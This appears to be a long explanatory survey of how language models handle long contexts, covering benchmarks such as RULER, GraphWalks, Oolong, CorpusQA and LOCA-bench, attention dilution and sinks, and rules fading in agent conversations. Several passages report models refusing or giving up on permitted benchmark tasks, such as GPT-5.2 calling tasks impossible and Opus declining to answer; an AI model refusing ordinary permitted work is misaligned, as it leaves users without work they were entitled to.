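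In the last experiment, models had to copy a list of 25 to 10,000 words in which every word was the same except one, such as "apples" among copies of "apple". Every model did worse as the list got longer. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced words that were not in the list. Unlike in the other experiments, the answer is as long as the input, so the test also measures how well a model writes long, repetitive text.

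### Objections to Chroma's study

Chroma makes a database that searches documents by meaning, so that a program can put only the relevant passages into a model's context. The company therefore benefits if people think that long contexts are unreliable. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote the study. Two of them cofounded Chroma, and Huber is its chief executive. However, the company published the code for its tests, so other researchers can repeat them.

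A more substantial objection is to the term "context rot" itself, which Anthropic has defined as a decline in a model's ability to recall information as the context grows. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* (2025) argues that this definition is incomplete, because models that were then a year old already scored above 90 percent on RULER. By that measure, leading models had little trouble with recall, so the problems users noticed in long sessions had to involve more than recall. However, RULER's original tests stopped at 128,000 tokens, so a high score on them does not show how well a model recalls information at a million.

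The results also mix failing to find a fact with declining to answer. The LongMemEval gap was largest for the Claude models, mostly because they said they could not tell. That is a failure if the answer is in the text, but a different one from returning a distractor. A company could change its model's score by training it to express doubt differently, without changing retrieval. The distractor experiment used only one needle per collection. In the copying test, Chroma set every model's reasoning to zero or the minimum, which is not how people run the strongest models now.

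These points cast more doubt on the size of the decline than on whether one occurred. The study's models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the sizes it measured no longer apply to the leading models.

### Scores at a million tokens

Anthropic now tests long contexts with GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI. The context contains a list of arrows between nodes, each with a meaningless code as its name. In the "parents" version, the model has to list every node with an arrow pointing to a given one, which is a search for several needles among many lookalikes. The breadth-first search (BFS) version asks for the nodes a certain number of steps away, so the model also has to follow a chain. The F1 score penalizes both missing and wrong nodes. If a node has ten parents and the model names nine of them plus one wrong node, it gets 90. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos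 5, from June, gives these scores:

| Task and size | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| BFS, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. When the context grew about fourfold, it lost 2.5 points on the parents task, while Opus 4.8, released shortly before it, lost 16. In mid-2026, longer contexts therefore still made single facts harder to find, but only slightly for the best model. That model lost much more when it had to follow arrows.

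The GPT-5.5 column comes from OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic scores questions with no correct nodes differently from the published benchmark and has clarified the prompt for the BFS task, which may explain part of the gap between the companies' scores. These differences don't affect the fall from 90.1 to 58.5 within GPT-5.5's own scores. Larger graphs also contain more arrows that could be mistaken for the right ones, so Chroma considers GraphWalks a poor measure of length alone. Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's figures for a million tokens through its public service, because the problems slightly exceed the window.

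Both companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated November 9, 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists the same million-token window for the new version. OpenAI's replacement is GPT-6.2.

Many companies no longer feature such tests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked the main result tables for four Chinese models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. The tables included none of the seven families of long-context tests they looked for, such as needle tests and RULER. All four companies led with coding and agent tasks instead. An agent that fixes software must find things in its context, but a coding score does not show whether a failure came from a missed fact or a bad plan.

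### Four and ten million tokens

The companies that sell the longest windows still use RULER. Subquadratic reports that its model Savant averages 92.6 percent across all 13 tasks at 4 million tokens. That score is above Hsieh and colleagues' threshold, on inputs more than 30 times as long as the longest in their original tests. Subquadratic lists no rivals' scores at that length because the models it compares with Savant can't accept such long inputs.

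An average over 13 tasks can hide large differences between them, since twelve perfect scores and one near 4 percent would also give 92.6. Mirendil reports that Fern 0.1, at 10 million tokens, scores 100 percent on finding a single needle, 90 percent on finding the right key among many, and 45 percent on questions that need several facts in sequence. By the standards of 2023, Fern has solved the problem at a length 78 times that of GPT-4 Turbo's whole window. The 90 percent score suggests that interference still causes one wrong answer in ten.

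No outside group has confirmed these results. According to Yang's *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, Mirendil used RULER as a basic check and planned to publish full long-context results later.

### Where position still matters

Chroma found no effect of position, while Liu and colleagues found a large one. Zhang and colleagues ran experiments that help explain the difference. They hid a grade-school math problem in the middle or at the end of other text and asked nine models to solve it. The other text was math problems with worked solutions, math problems without solutions, or ordinary prose. They tested each combination of model, position, surrounding text and length on 50 problems, so each problem accounts for 2 percentage points of accuracy.

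The table pairs each older model with its successor from the same company. Each cell gives accuracy with the problem at the end, then in the middle.

| Model | Solved problems as filler, 64,000 tokens | Unsolved problems as filler, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash | 96%, 8% | 98%, 22% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100%, 68% | 100%, 44% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 90%, 56% | 90%, 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96%, 98% | 100%, 64% |
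| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98%, 98% | 94%, 80% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100%, 96% | 100%, 68% |
| Kimi k2.5 | 98%, 92% | 94%, 40% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94%, 96% | 98%, 78% |

When the filler was solved problems, three of the four newer models did about as well in the middle of the context as at the end. When the filler was unsolved problems, all four lost 20 points or more in a context of 8,000 tokens, which is less than 1 percent of a million-token window. The ninth model, the small Qwen 2.5-7B, got almost nothing right in the middle, even with 8,000 tokens of solved problems.

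Distance can't be the main cause of such a loss at 8,000 tokens. When the target problem was in the middle, 76 percent of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22 percent when it was at the end, so the models had often answered the wrong question. In a list of unsolved problems, the last one looks like the one that needs an answer, which makes it harder for a model to pick one from the middle.

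Zhang and colleagues also placed a second copy of the problem at the end, which brought accuracy at 8,000 tokens to within 4 points of the normal score for all nine models. The filler had therefore not damaged the models' ability to do the math. Because a copy at the end largely recreates the easy condition, this test can't determine whether the copy in the middle was hard to find or hard to recognize as the task.

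Position thus seems to matter when the surrounding text competes with the target, as it did with Liu and colleagues' distractors and Zhang and colleagues' math problems. Chroma found no difference between positions when it tested needles without competing text. An agent's context is closer to the first case, since its current instruction may be in the middle of many older ones.

### Attention dilution

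The simplest candidate for the effect of length is that an attention head divides a fixed total among more tokens. Suppose the token that holds a fact scores 10 and N irrelevant tokens score 0. The fact then receives

attention weight = e^10 / (e^10 + N)

Since e^10 is about 22,000, the weight is 0.96 when N is 1,000 and 0.02 when N is a million. The table also includes a fact that matches the question less closely and scores 7.

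| Irrelevant tokens | Weight on a fact scoring 10 | Weight on a fact scoring 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 |

In a short text, the head gives both facts nearly all of its attention. At 10,000 tokens, it still attends strongly to the close match but barely to the loose one. Chroma's first experiment showed the same pattern. Needles that resembled the question less were easy to find in short texts but became hard to find sooner as the texts grew. This would also explain why length did so much more harm in NoLiMa when shared words were removed.

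In real text, the scores of irrelevant tokens vary rather than all being 0. If they vary like random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of 1,000 scores will be around 6.5 and the highest of a million around 10. A longer text is therefore more likely to contain an irrelevant token that happens to match the question as well as the fact does.

An attention head can offset dilution by scoring the fact a few points higher. A model also has many heads, and Gao, Chen and Huang found that answer quality falls much less than the attention on the right passage does. A reasoning model can copy the relevant lines into its reasoning, where they are few and close to the answer.

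With sparse attention, a fact that scores 10 and is among 512 selected positions gets a weight of 0.98 however long the text is. Savant's high score at 4 million tokens suggests that a selection step can work well at that length, at least for the kind of needle RULER uses.

Sharper attention would not fix every error. In Gong's N-back tests, the attention heads usually attended to the right letter, and the mistake arose when the model read out that letter's content.

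### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may also make a distant fact harder to find, because attention a head gives to the first token is not available for the fact. Rizwan and colleagues cite measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a model with 15 billion parameters, which gave 46.7 percent of its attention to the first token on average and 83 percent in one layer. Qiu and colleagues then added a gate to each head, a learned factor that lets the head output almost nothing, and the average fell to 4.8 percent. When they extended the window beyond the training length, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, while the ungated one scored 31.7.

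This is suggestive, but the gate changes other things besides the sink. The effect a sink can have is also limited. A sink that takes half of a head's attention at most halves the weight on the fact, while going from a thousand to a million irrelevant tokens in the example above cuts that weight by a factor of 44. Sinks are also largest when a head has nothing relevant to attend to, which is when the loss matters least.

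According to Rizwan and colleagues, nobody has published measurements of attention sinks at a million tokens. Qiu and colleagues stopped at 128,000. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with a million-token window, uses the same kind of gate in 24 of its 93 layers and replaces ordinary attention in the other 69 with a fixed-size state. Its developers have published benchmark scores but not how much attention goes to the first token.

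Rizwan and colleagues ran their own tests on models with about a million parameters and texts of at most 768 tokens, so these tests can't fill that gap. In one test, a network trained to predict every token put 31.6 percent of its attention on the first token, while the same network trained to produce only the final answer put 4.9 percent there. Accuracy was about the same, at 32.0 and 33.3 percent, so the attention sink did not seem to interfere with finding the answer. But picking one of the four candidate values in the text at random would score 25 percent, and a test in which both networks retrieve so little can't show much about how far a sink harms retrieval.

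The gate did not clearly reduce the sink in these small models. Repeated runs of the ungated network gave sinks between 9 and 46 percent, a spread far larger than the gate's effect. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, which was trained for far longer.

### Position encoding and training texts

Stretching a model's position encoding beyond the lengths it saw in training can make distant facts harder to find. Chroma used YaRN to extend the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, so part of their decline may come from the stretching. Kimi K3 has no position encoding to stretch, but it differs from other models in too many ways for its scores to show how much this helps.

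The evidence better supports a lack of long training texts as the cause of poor retrieval, because the amount of training on long texts predicted retrieval better than any other factor Ramirez and colleagues varied. Subquadratic has since trained Savant directly on sequences of several million tokens.

Training could also produce the U-shaped curve. In most texts, the words that help predict the next one are nearby, so attention heads learn to favor recent tokens. The opening of a document often states its subject, which stays useful throughout. A detail from the middle rarely matters much later, so models get little training in retrieving it.

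## How well models combine information spread across a long text

The gap between Fern's scores on single needles and on questions that need several facts suggests that looking up a fact and combining many facts are different tasks. Suppose a context holds 1,000 customer reviews of a backpack, about 100,000 tokens in all, each with a date and a customer number. A user might ask for a single fact, such as what customer 48213 wrote about the zipper, or ask something that requires combining many reviews, such as whether zipper complaints became more common after the maker changed its supplier in March.

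Finding one customer's comment among 1,000 reviews is a needle test, so the model can ignore the other 999. To compare complaints before and after March, the model has to judge every review, sort the judgments by date and work out two percentages. If it judged each review correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 1,000 right about once in 23,000 attempts. A few errors might not change the comparison, but they could make an exact count wrong.

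Putting the question at the end also makes the task harder, because tokens attend only backward and the model has processed all the reviews before it reaches the question. It then has to go back over them, and a reasoning model may do so by writing a label for each one. At eight tokens per review, that list takes 8,000 tokens.

### Scope, dispersion and depth

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measure such differences with three properties of a question and its evidence, the passages needed to answer it:

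scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

depth = number of steps on the longest chain of dependent steps that ends in the answer

Here L is the length of the text in tokens, S is the number of evidence tokens, and H is the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Scope is the share of the text that is evidence, and dispersion is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence.

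One question in the study is which of two films came out first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*. Suppose the text has 100,000 tokens, and the release years are in two passages of 300 tokens that start at tokens 10,000 and 60,000. Then S, the total length of the two passages, is 600 tokens, and H, the distance from the start of the first to the end of the second, is 50,300. The scope is 0.6 percent, and the dispersion is 49,700 / 99,400, or 0.5. The depth is 2, because the model can look up each year separately but needs both before it can compare them. If the second passage started at token 11,000, the dispersion would fall to 0.007, while the scope and depth would stay the same. A third film would raise the scope to 0.9 percent but leave the depth at 2. Asking who directed the earlier film would raise the depth to 3.

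The dispersion formula uses only the first and last pieces of evidence and the total amount. Two passages at opposite ends of a text therefore score as high as fifty spread evenly through it, although the fifty are probably harder to collect.

Qin and colleagues collected 6,550 questions from 17 existing sources, with texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For the median question, the evidence makes up 0.66 percent of the text. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B answered each question three times. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the effect of each property while holding constant the other properties, the question's source and the model.

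The table shows how many percentage points the score changes when a property rises from its 25th to its 75th percentile among questions from the same source. The last two columns show the effect of the same percentile rise in text length when the property is low (25th percentile) or high (75th).

| Property | Change in score | Effect of longer text when property is low | Effect of longer text when property is high |
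|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | | |
| Scope | −2.14 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −1.16 | −1.82 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.13 | −2.01 |

According to the abstract, performance degrades "sharply" with length when the evidence is dispersed. The measured loss is 2.01 points, compared with 1.13 when the evidence is close together, and the models' average score is about 85 percent. Dispersion therefore adds less than one wrong answer per hundred questions to the loss from a longer text. For depth, the difference between the last two columns could be due to chance. Adding the three properties to a regression that already included length, source and model improved its predictions by only 0.6 percent.

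Some of the study's design choices probably make the effects look smaller than they are. For sources that did not mark the evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered it correctly from the evidence alone in all three attempts. This removes questions that are hard even in a short text. The study also based each question's depth on reasoning steps written by a model, and a second model assigned the same depth to only 66 percent of the questions. Such noise usually makes an estimated effect smaller.

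The study is also observational. Qin and colleagues compared existing questions without lengthening any text or moving any evidence, so other differences between the questions could explain part of the results. They suggest varying the surrounding text while keeping the evidence and reasoning fixed.

Individual models also differed from the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with more evidence, while the other three scored lower. Greater depth lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 2.78 points and that of Qwen3.8-27B by only 0.66.

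Models did worse on questions that were moderately demanding in several ways than on questions that were very demanding in only one. They scored 5.4 points below their average on 164 questions that were above the median for all three properties but not in the top tenth for any. On questions in the top tenth for one property and at or below the median for the others, they scored 2.8 points below average. The hardest group combined deep reasoning with widely dispersed evidence, and models scored 8 points below average on it. However, 62 percent of its questions came from SciTrek, which asks models to count, sort and compare information across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, deep questions with dispersed evidence were only 0.8 points harder than shallow ones.

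### Counting and comparing across a whole text

Aggregation tasks require a model to combine many small judgments into one result. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this with short texts that are easy to classify, such as spam messages and app reviews. Hundreds or thousands of these texts are put into one context, each with a date and a user number. The questions concern the most common label, the labels of certain users' texts, or changes over time. If the answer is a number, the score is 0.75 to the power of the error, so a model that counts 43 instead of 40 gets 42 percent.

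The models in the table date from 2025. The scores are percentages, by length of text in tokens.

| Model | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 82 | 62 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 76 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 56 | 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62 | 47 | 23 |

Errors in labelling individual items explain little of the decline. Bertsch and colleagues repeated the test with the correct label written next to every item, so the models only had to pick out the relevant items and add them up. Four models' scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger in longer texts. The main difficulty was therefore keeping track of the items and combining them.

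Many of the failures were missing answers. At a length of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit without answering on 45 percent of the questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 64 percent. GPT-5.2 often replied that the task was impossible. At the same length, it attempted 32 percent of the questions and got 53 percent of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83 percent and got 45 percent of those right, so GPT-5.2 solved fewer than half as many questions overall. A low score on Oolong can therefore result from running out of output tokens or giving up, as well as from combining information poorly.

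Scores from 2026 suggest slow progress for models that read the text directly. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64 percent on 50 Oolong questions at 128,000 tokens when reading directly, and between 70 and 86 percent in agent harnesses. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance began to decline at about 40,000 tokens, which is 4 percent of a million-token window. OpenAI has since replaced both models.

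*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models combine information across whole collections of documents. The researchers, at Alibaba, collected company reports, university statistics and real estate documents. One question is which universities have a graduation rate above 90 percent and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. To get reliable reference answers, the researchers put the figures from all the documents into a table and ran a database query on it, but they gave the models only the documents.

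Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 80 percent of the questions correctly with collections of up to 128,000 tokens and 51 percent with collections of up to a million. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78 to 37 percent, and MiniMax-M1 from 71 to 12. GPT-5 scored highest at 128,000 tokens, with 82 percent, but could not accept a million. All these models date from 2025 and have successors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop to 51 percent on the larger collections does not show that it read each document less accurately in the longer text. The larger collections averaged almost ten times as many tokens as the smaller ones, so their questions required many more facts. If a model read every document equally well in both cases, its errors were independent, and any single error made the answer wrong, a score of 80 percent on the small collections would become 12 percent on the large ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better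 than that, partly because some errors don't change an answer.

The task is also hard for people. Lu and colleagues gave a human expert 12 questions at each text length and up to 90 minutes per question. The expert got 75 percent right at 128,000 tokens and 50 percent at a million, and gave up or ran out of time on every question at 4 million.

### Harder searches at the same length

In CorpusQA, the amount of work grows with the length of the text. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker of Nvidia (2026) varied the work while keeping the length at about 128,000 tokens. They gave models a list of about 26,000 random eight-letter words. The basic task is to find the only five consecutive words in alphabetical order. A list of that size also contains about a thousand sorted runs of four words, all of which the model has to reject.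 An easier version asks for five consecutive words that each meet a condition on their letters, such as containing a certain string.

They then made the tasks harder in several ways. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three models from early 2026 with high reasoning effort and at most 16,000 output tokens. A near-sorted run is five consecutive words with two neighboring words in the wrong order.

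| Axis | Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Find five words that meet conditions on their letters | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| Quantifier | Find every such run (there is still only one) | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Decoys | Find every such run among many words that meet one condition | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Computation | Find five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
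| Quantifier | Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Decoys | Find five words in order, with eight near-sorted runs scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Structure | The same, with the eight near-sorted runs next to the right one | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Alphabetical order is harder to check than letters because the model has to compare each word with its neighbor. Finding the longest run is harder still because the model cannot stop at the first good candidate and has to remember the best one so far. The rise for Opus in the second row is misleading because all its failures on the starting task were refusals.

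The last two rows show that the position of the decoys matters more than their number. Eight nearly sorted runs scattered through the list reduced every model's score almost to zero, but the same eight runs placed next to the correct one did not lower scores. In lists of words from real documents, the task was easier with clustered decoys than with none, and Opus's score rose from 61 to 93 percent. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of nearly sorted runs stands out from the rest of the list, so the model can find that region first and then compare the runs within it.

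The number of candidates also matters, even when the number of tokens stays the same. If the words are shorter, 128,000 tokens can hold 60,000 of them instead of the usual 26,000. GPT-5.4, now allowed 128,000 output tokens, fell from 92 percent with 26,000 words to 10 percent with 60,000. The test covered only this model.

GPT-5.4 scored 92 percent on the basic task, but only 62 percent when limited to 16,000 output tokens. Reaching the output limit was the main cause of failure for all models, but raising it did not always help. When Jain and Velingker raised Opus's limit to 64,000 on a few questions it had failed to finish, it either ran out of tokens again or wrote more than 50,000 and then declined to answer. When models did give a wrong answer, even its first word was wrong, so they had failed to find the run rather than miscopied it.

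A short program could solve every version of these tasks in less than a second, and an agent that can run code would probably write one. The results therefore apply to work that a model has to do by reading, such as checking a long contract for clauses that contradict each other. A program can't compare the clauses, and those that might conflict are scattered through the text.

### Length when the model can recite the passage

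Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a longer input makes a model worse at solving a problem even when the model can find everything it needs. They kept each problem the same and changed only the length of the input, by inserting up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the evidence and the question. The short problems came from tests of school math, general knowledge and programming, plus a simple task where the model sees the values of 50 variables and adds up three of them.

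One study tested retrieval by asking the model to repeat the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any deviation as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B repeated 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without filler, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24 percent.

Replacing the essays with spaces reduced the loss but did not eliminate it. One problem set x1 to 100, x2 equal to x1, and x3 to x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model restated the conditions and worked out that x2 is 100, but then answered that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

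Du and colleagues made two further changes to isolate length:

- They put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question stayed next to each other. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 percent for Llama and 17 percent for Mistral 7B.
- They left the filler in its original place but blocked the model from attending to it. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy on the variable task fell from 97 to 47 percent, and on school math from 86 to 67 percent.

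Each change removes only one possible cause. Blocking the filler stops it from taking attention, but the question is still 30,000 positions from the evidence, and rotary position encoding makes attention scores depend on distance. Putting the evidence next to the question shortens the distance, but thousands of spaces still compete for attention, and a text that begins with 30,000 spaces is unlike ordinary training data. Together, the results show that filler can harm a model's performance without any misleading content. They don't show that length has an effect separate from distance and competition for attention.

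"Perfect retrieval" is also a narrow condition, because the model recited the evidence in one call and solved the problem in another. Copying a passage is easy once the copy has begun, because an induction head can follow the text word by word. Solving a problem requires fetching particular numbers in a particular order, and the model may fail at that even if it could recite the whole passage.

The effect was much weaker in the larger models of the time. With 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math, 1 point on general knowledge and none on the variable task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school math. Du and colleagues did not measure recitation for these models, which sometimes refused to repeat long passages. They also tested a Claude model, but its scores on the variable task match its scores on programming at every length. This looks like a copying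 error, so its results are unreliable.

One simple remedy is to split the task into two calls. In the first, the model copies the relevant passages out of the long text, and in the second, it solves the problem from the copy alone. In a test with 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score on school math from 36 to 67 percent. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks. The remedy works only if the model copies the right passages, so it doesn't suit tasks where most of the text is relevant.

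The effect seems to have shrunk in the newer models studied by Qin and colleagues. When the evidence was close together, the four models scored 1.13 points lower on average in longer texts, though Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher. Distance and filler therefore probably explain little of the difficulty that current models have with texts of up to 256,000 tokens. Neither study covers texts of a million tokens.

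### Tasks that long windows serve well

Models now do well on questions that require combining a few facts from several documents. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, wrote 100 such questions for its test AA-LCR, each about a set of documents averaging 100,000 tokens. A question might ask the model to compare financial figures across several company reports. In August 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 69 percent, and human testers typically got 40 to 60 percent right on their first attempt. In late 2026, Kimi K3 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3. Part of the rise comes from a change in grading in August, which raised scores slightly on the updated tests, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

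Smaller and cheaper models score nearly as well. Subquadratic reports 84.5 percent for Savant, 84.2 for GPT-6 Luna and 81.8 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones very well, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* does not include it among the nine tests in the company's current index.

Long windows are also useful when a search would miss much of the evidence. Bertsch and colleagues asked GPT-5 questions about transcripts of a role-playing show, such as how often the players cast a certain spell. GPT-5 scored 16 points lower when it had to search a 55,000-token transcript in up to five steps than when it read the whole transcript. Lu and colleagues found a larger gap at a million tokens, where Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 51 percent of the CorpusQA questions when it read everything and 17 percent when a search program picked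 passages for it. The model reached 45 percent when it read the documents piece by piece and kept notes.

A model can answer a question about medical records correctly and still leave something out. On a test that requires combining information from long, fragmented patient files, Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Sol at 98.9 percent for accuracy. Scores are much lower on a stricter measure, which counts an answer only if it is complete and contradicts nothing in the file. One of the leading models scores 61.1 percent on that measure.

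## How agents fill their windows, and how the contents are managed

An agent's context grows with every command it runs, unlike the finished texts used in most of the tests described so far. Most of what accumulates is material the agent has read rather than written.

### What takes up the space

In *Context engineering*, a developer guide on Anthropic's site, Isabella He (2026) broke down the context of a research agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent read eight review articles on species used in aging research, each about 41,000 tokens long, took notes and wrote a comparison. By its fifth and last call, the context held 335,279 tokens. The articles made up 96.3 percent of it, the agent's tool calls (including its notes) 1.9 percent, its other text 1.7 percent and the user's request 0.1 percent.

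This is an extreme case, because the guide uses long articles to push the context past 200,000 tokens. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports a lower share for an agent that fixed real software bugs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, with file-reading operations taking 76.1 percent of the tokens. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found the same general pattern in logs of real user sessions with newer models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2), where tool results took up the largest part of the context and kept growing.

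Tool descriptions take up space before the agent has done anything. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 480 tokens each, to a short conversation. This raised the average context at the fifth turn from 2,639 to 12,623 tokens, so the descriptions made up almost four-fifths of it.

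Reasoning makes up much of an agent's output but little of its context window. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), reasoning made up 46 to 68 percent of a Gemma model's output and 29 to 41 percent of a Qwen model's, depending on the task. *TraceLab* (2026) collected logs of 357,161 model calls by coding agents. In 216,823 of those calls, OpenAI's Codex agent wrote 36.8 million reasoning tokens, or about 170 per call. By comparison, one source file can add several thousand tokens to the window.

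### LOCA-bench: the same task in a larger environment

The accumulated material would do little harm if agents could ignore what they don't need. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests whether they can by giving them the same written task in simulated workplaces of different sizes. In one task, the agent has to find a student's final exams and enter them in a spreadsheet. The course site announces some exams, others appear only in emails, and some courses have none. A generator can add any number of courses and irrelevant messages without changing the task's wording.

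The researchers measure an environment's size by running a script that makes the tool calls needed to read all the relevant information, then counting the tokens in the combined output. They built five versions of each of 15 tasks at each of seven sizes, which gives 75 runs per model and size. Another script checks the final result, such as the finished spreadsheet, and gives no partial credit. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at four of the sizes, which are given in tokens.

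| Model | Window | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96 | 84 | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72 | 60 | 39 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64 | 40 | 21 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130,000 | 79 | 61 | 11 | 7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 75 | 39 | 8 | 3 |

When a context outgrew the window, the harness kept only the most recent part, so some of Claude's and DeepSeek's losses at the largest size come from text that had been cut. Truncation doesn't explain Gemini's result, because its window was four times the size of the largest environment.

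Zeng and colleagues read through the runs and found errors that were rare in small environments:

- **Stopping early.** An agent had to list all products in an online shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100, found no match and ended the task, although the shop had more than 200.
- **Missed constraints.** The instructions said to keep the column names of an existing file. The agent never opened the file and made up its own names.
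- **Distorted values.** An agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46.
- **Incomplete reasoning.** In the exam task, an agent used the course announcements and ignored the emails.

The number of tool calls agents made rose with the size of the environment up to about 96,000 tokens. For most models it then leveled off, even though larger environments contained more to read.

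Although the wording of the task stays fixed, a student with more courses has more exams to enter, and one wrong entry fails the whole task. As with the larger collections in CorpusQA, part of the decline would therefore be expected even if the longer context had no effect on the model.

The scores are also out of date. By August, Lin, Ang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Alibaba, had measured 87 percent at 128,000 tokens for Qwen3.8-Max in an agent that summarized its history from time to time. Their paper, *Context as an Environment*, also lists a score of 49 percent at 256,000 tokens for MiniMax M3, whose predecessor M2.1 had scored 5 percent.

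### Rules that fade as a conversation grows

Gamage examined the missed constraints more closely, using 12 models and scripted debugging conversations of up to 25 turns. At the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as the incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At the end of the conversation, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and a program checked it against every rule. The table shows the percentage of 30 reports that followed a rule in runs without the extra tool descriptions.

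| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 33 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Never use the word "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
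| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60 | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 | End with an audit tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 33 |

Mistral's report could therefore include the required incident number and still break the rule on bullet points. But compliance with most other prohibitions stayed at 90 percent or more, and Qwen often left out the closing tag that the policy required. The prohibitions that faded were on bullet points and code blocks, which models tend to use in technical reports. Rules against strong habits may fade more than prohibitions in general. Gamage has results for individual rules from only four models. One of them, Nemotron, followed the rule on bullet points erratically, and another, Gemma 4 31B, broke no rule in any of these conversations.

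Gamage's explanation is that later text competes with the policy for attention. Gamage also considers, and cannot rule out, that the context fills with examples of a required phrase because the model includes it in every reply. Induction heads could copy those examples, whereas replies without bullet points give them nothing to copy.

The content of the added text mattered more than its length. The tool descriptions increased rule-breaking in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. When Gamage used descriptions of neutral monitoring tools of about the same length instead, rule-breaking rose 38 percent as much in Gemini and not at all in Llama. This fits the earlier evidence on interference, since the conversation, like the tool descriptions, was about running servers. The contexts never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, so a model can lose track of a rule long before its window fills.

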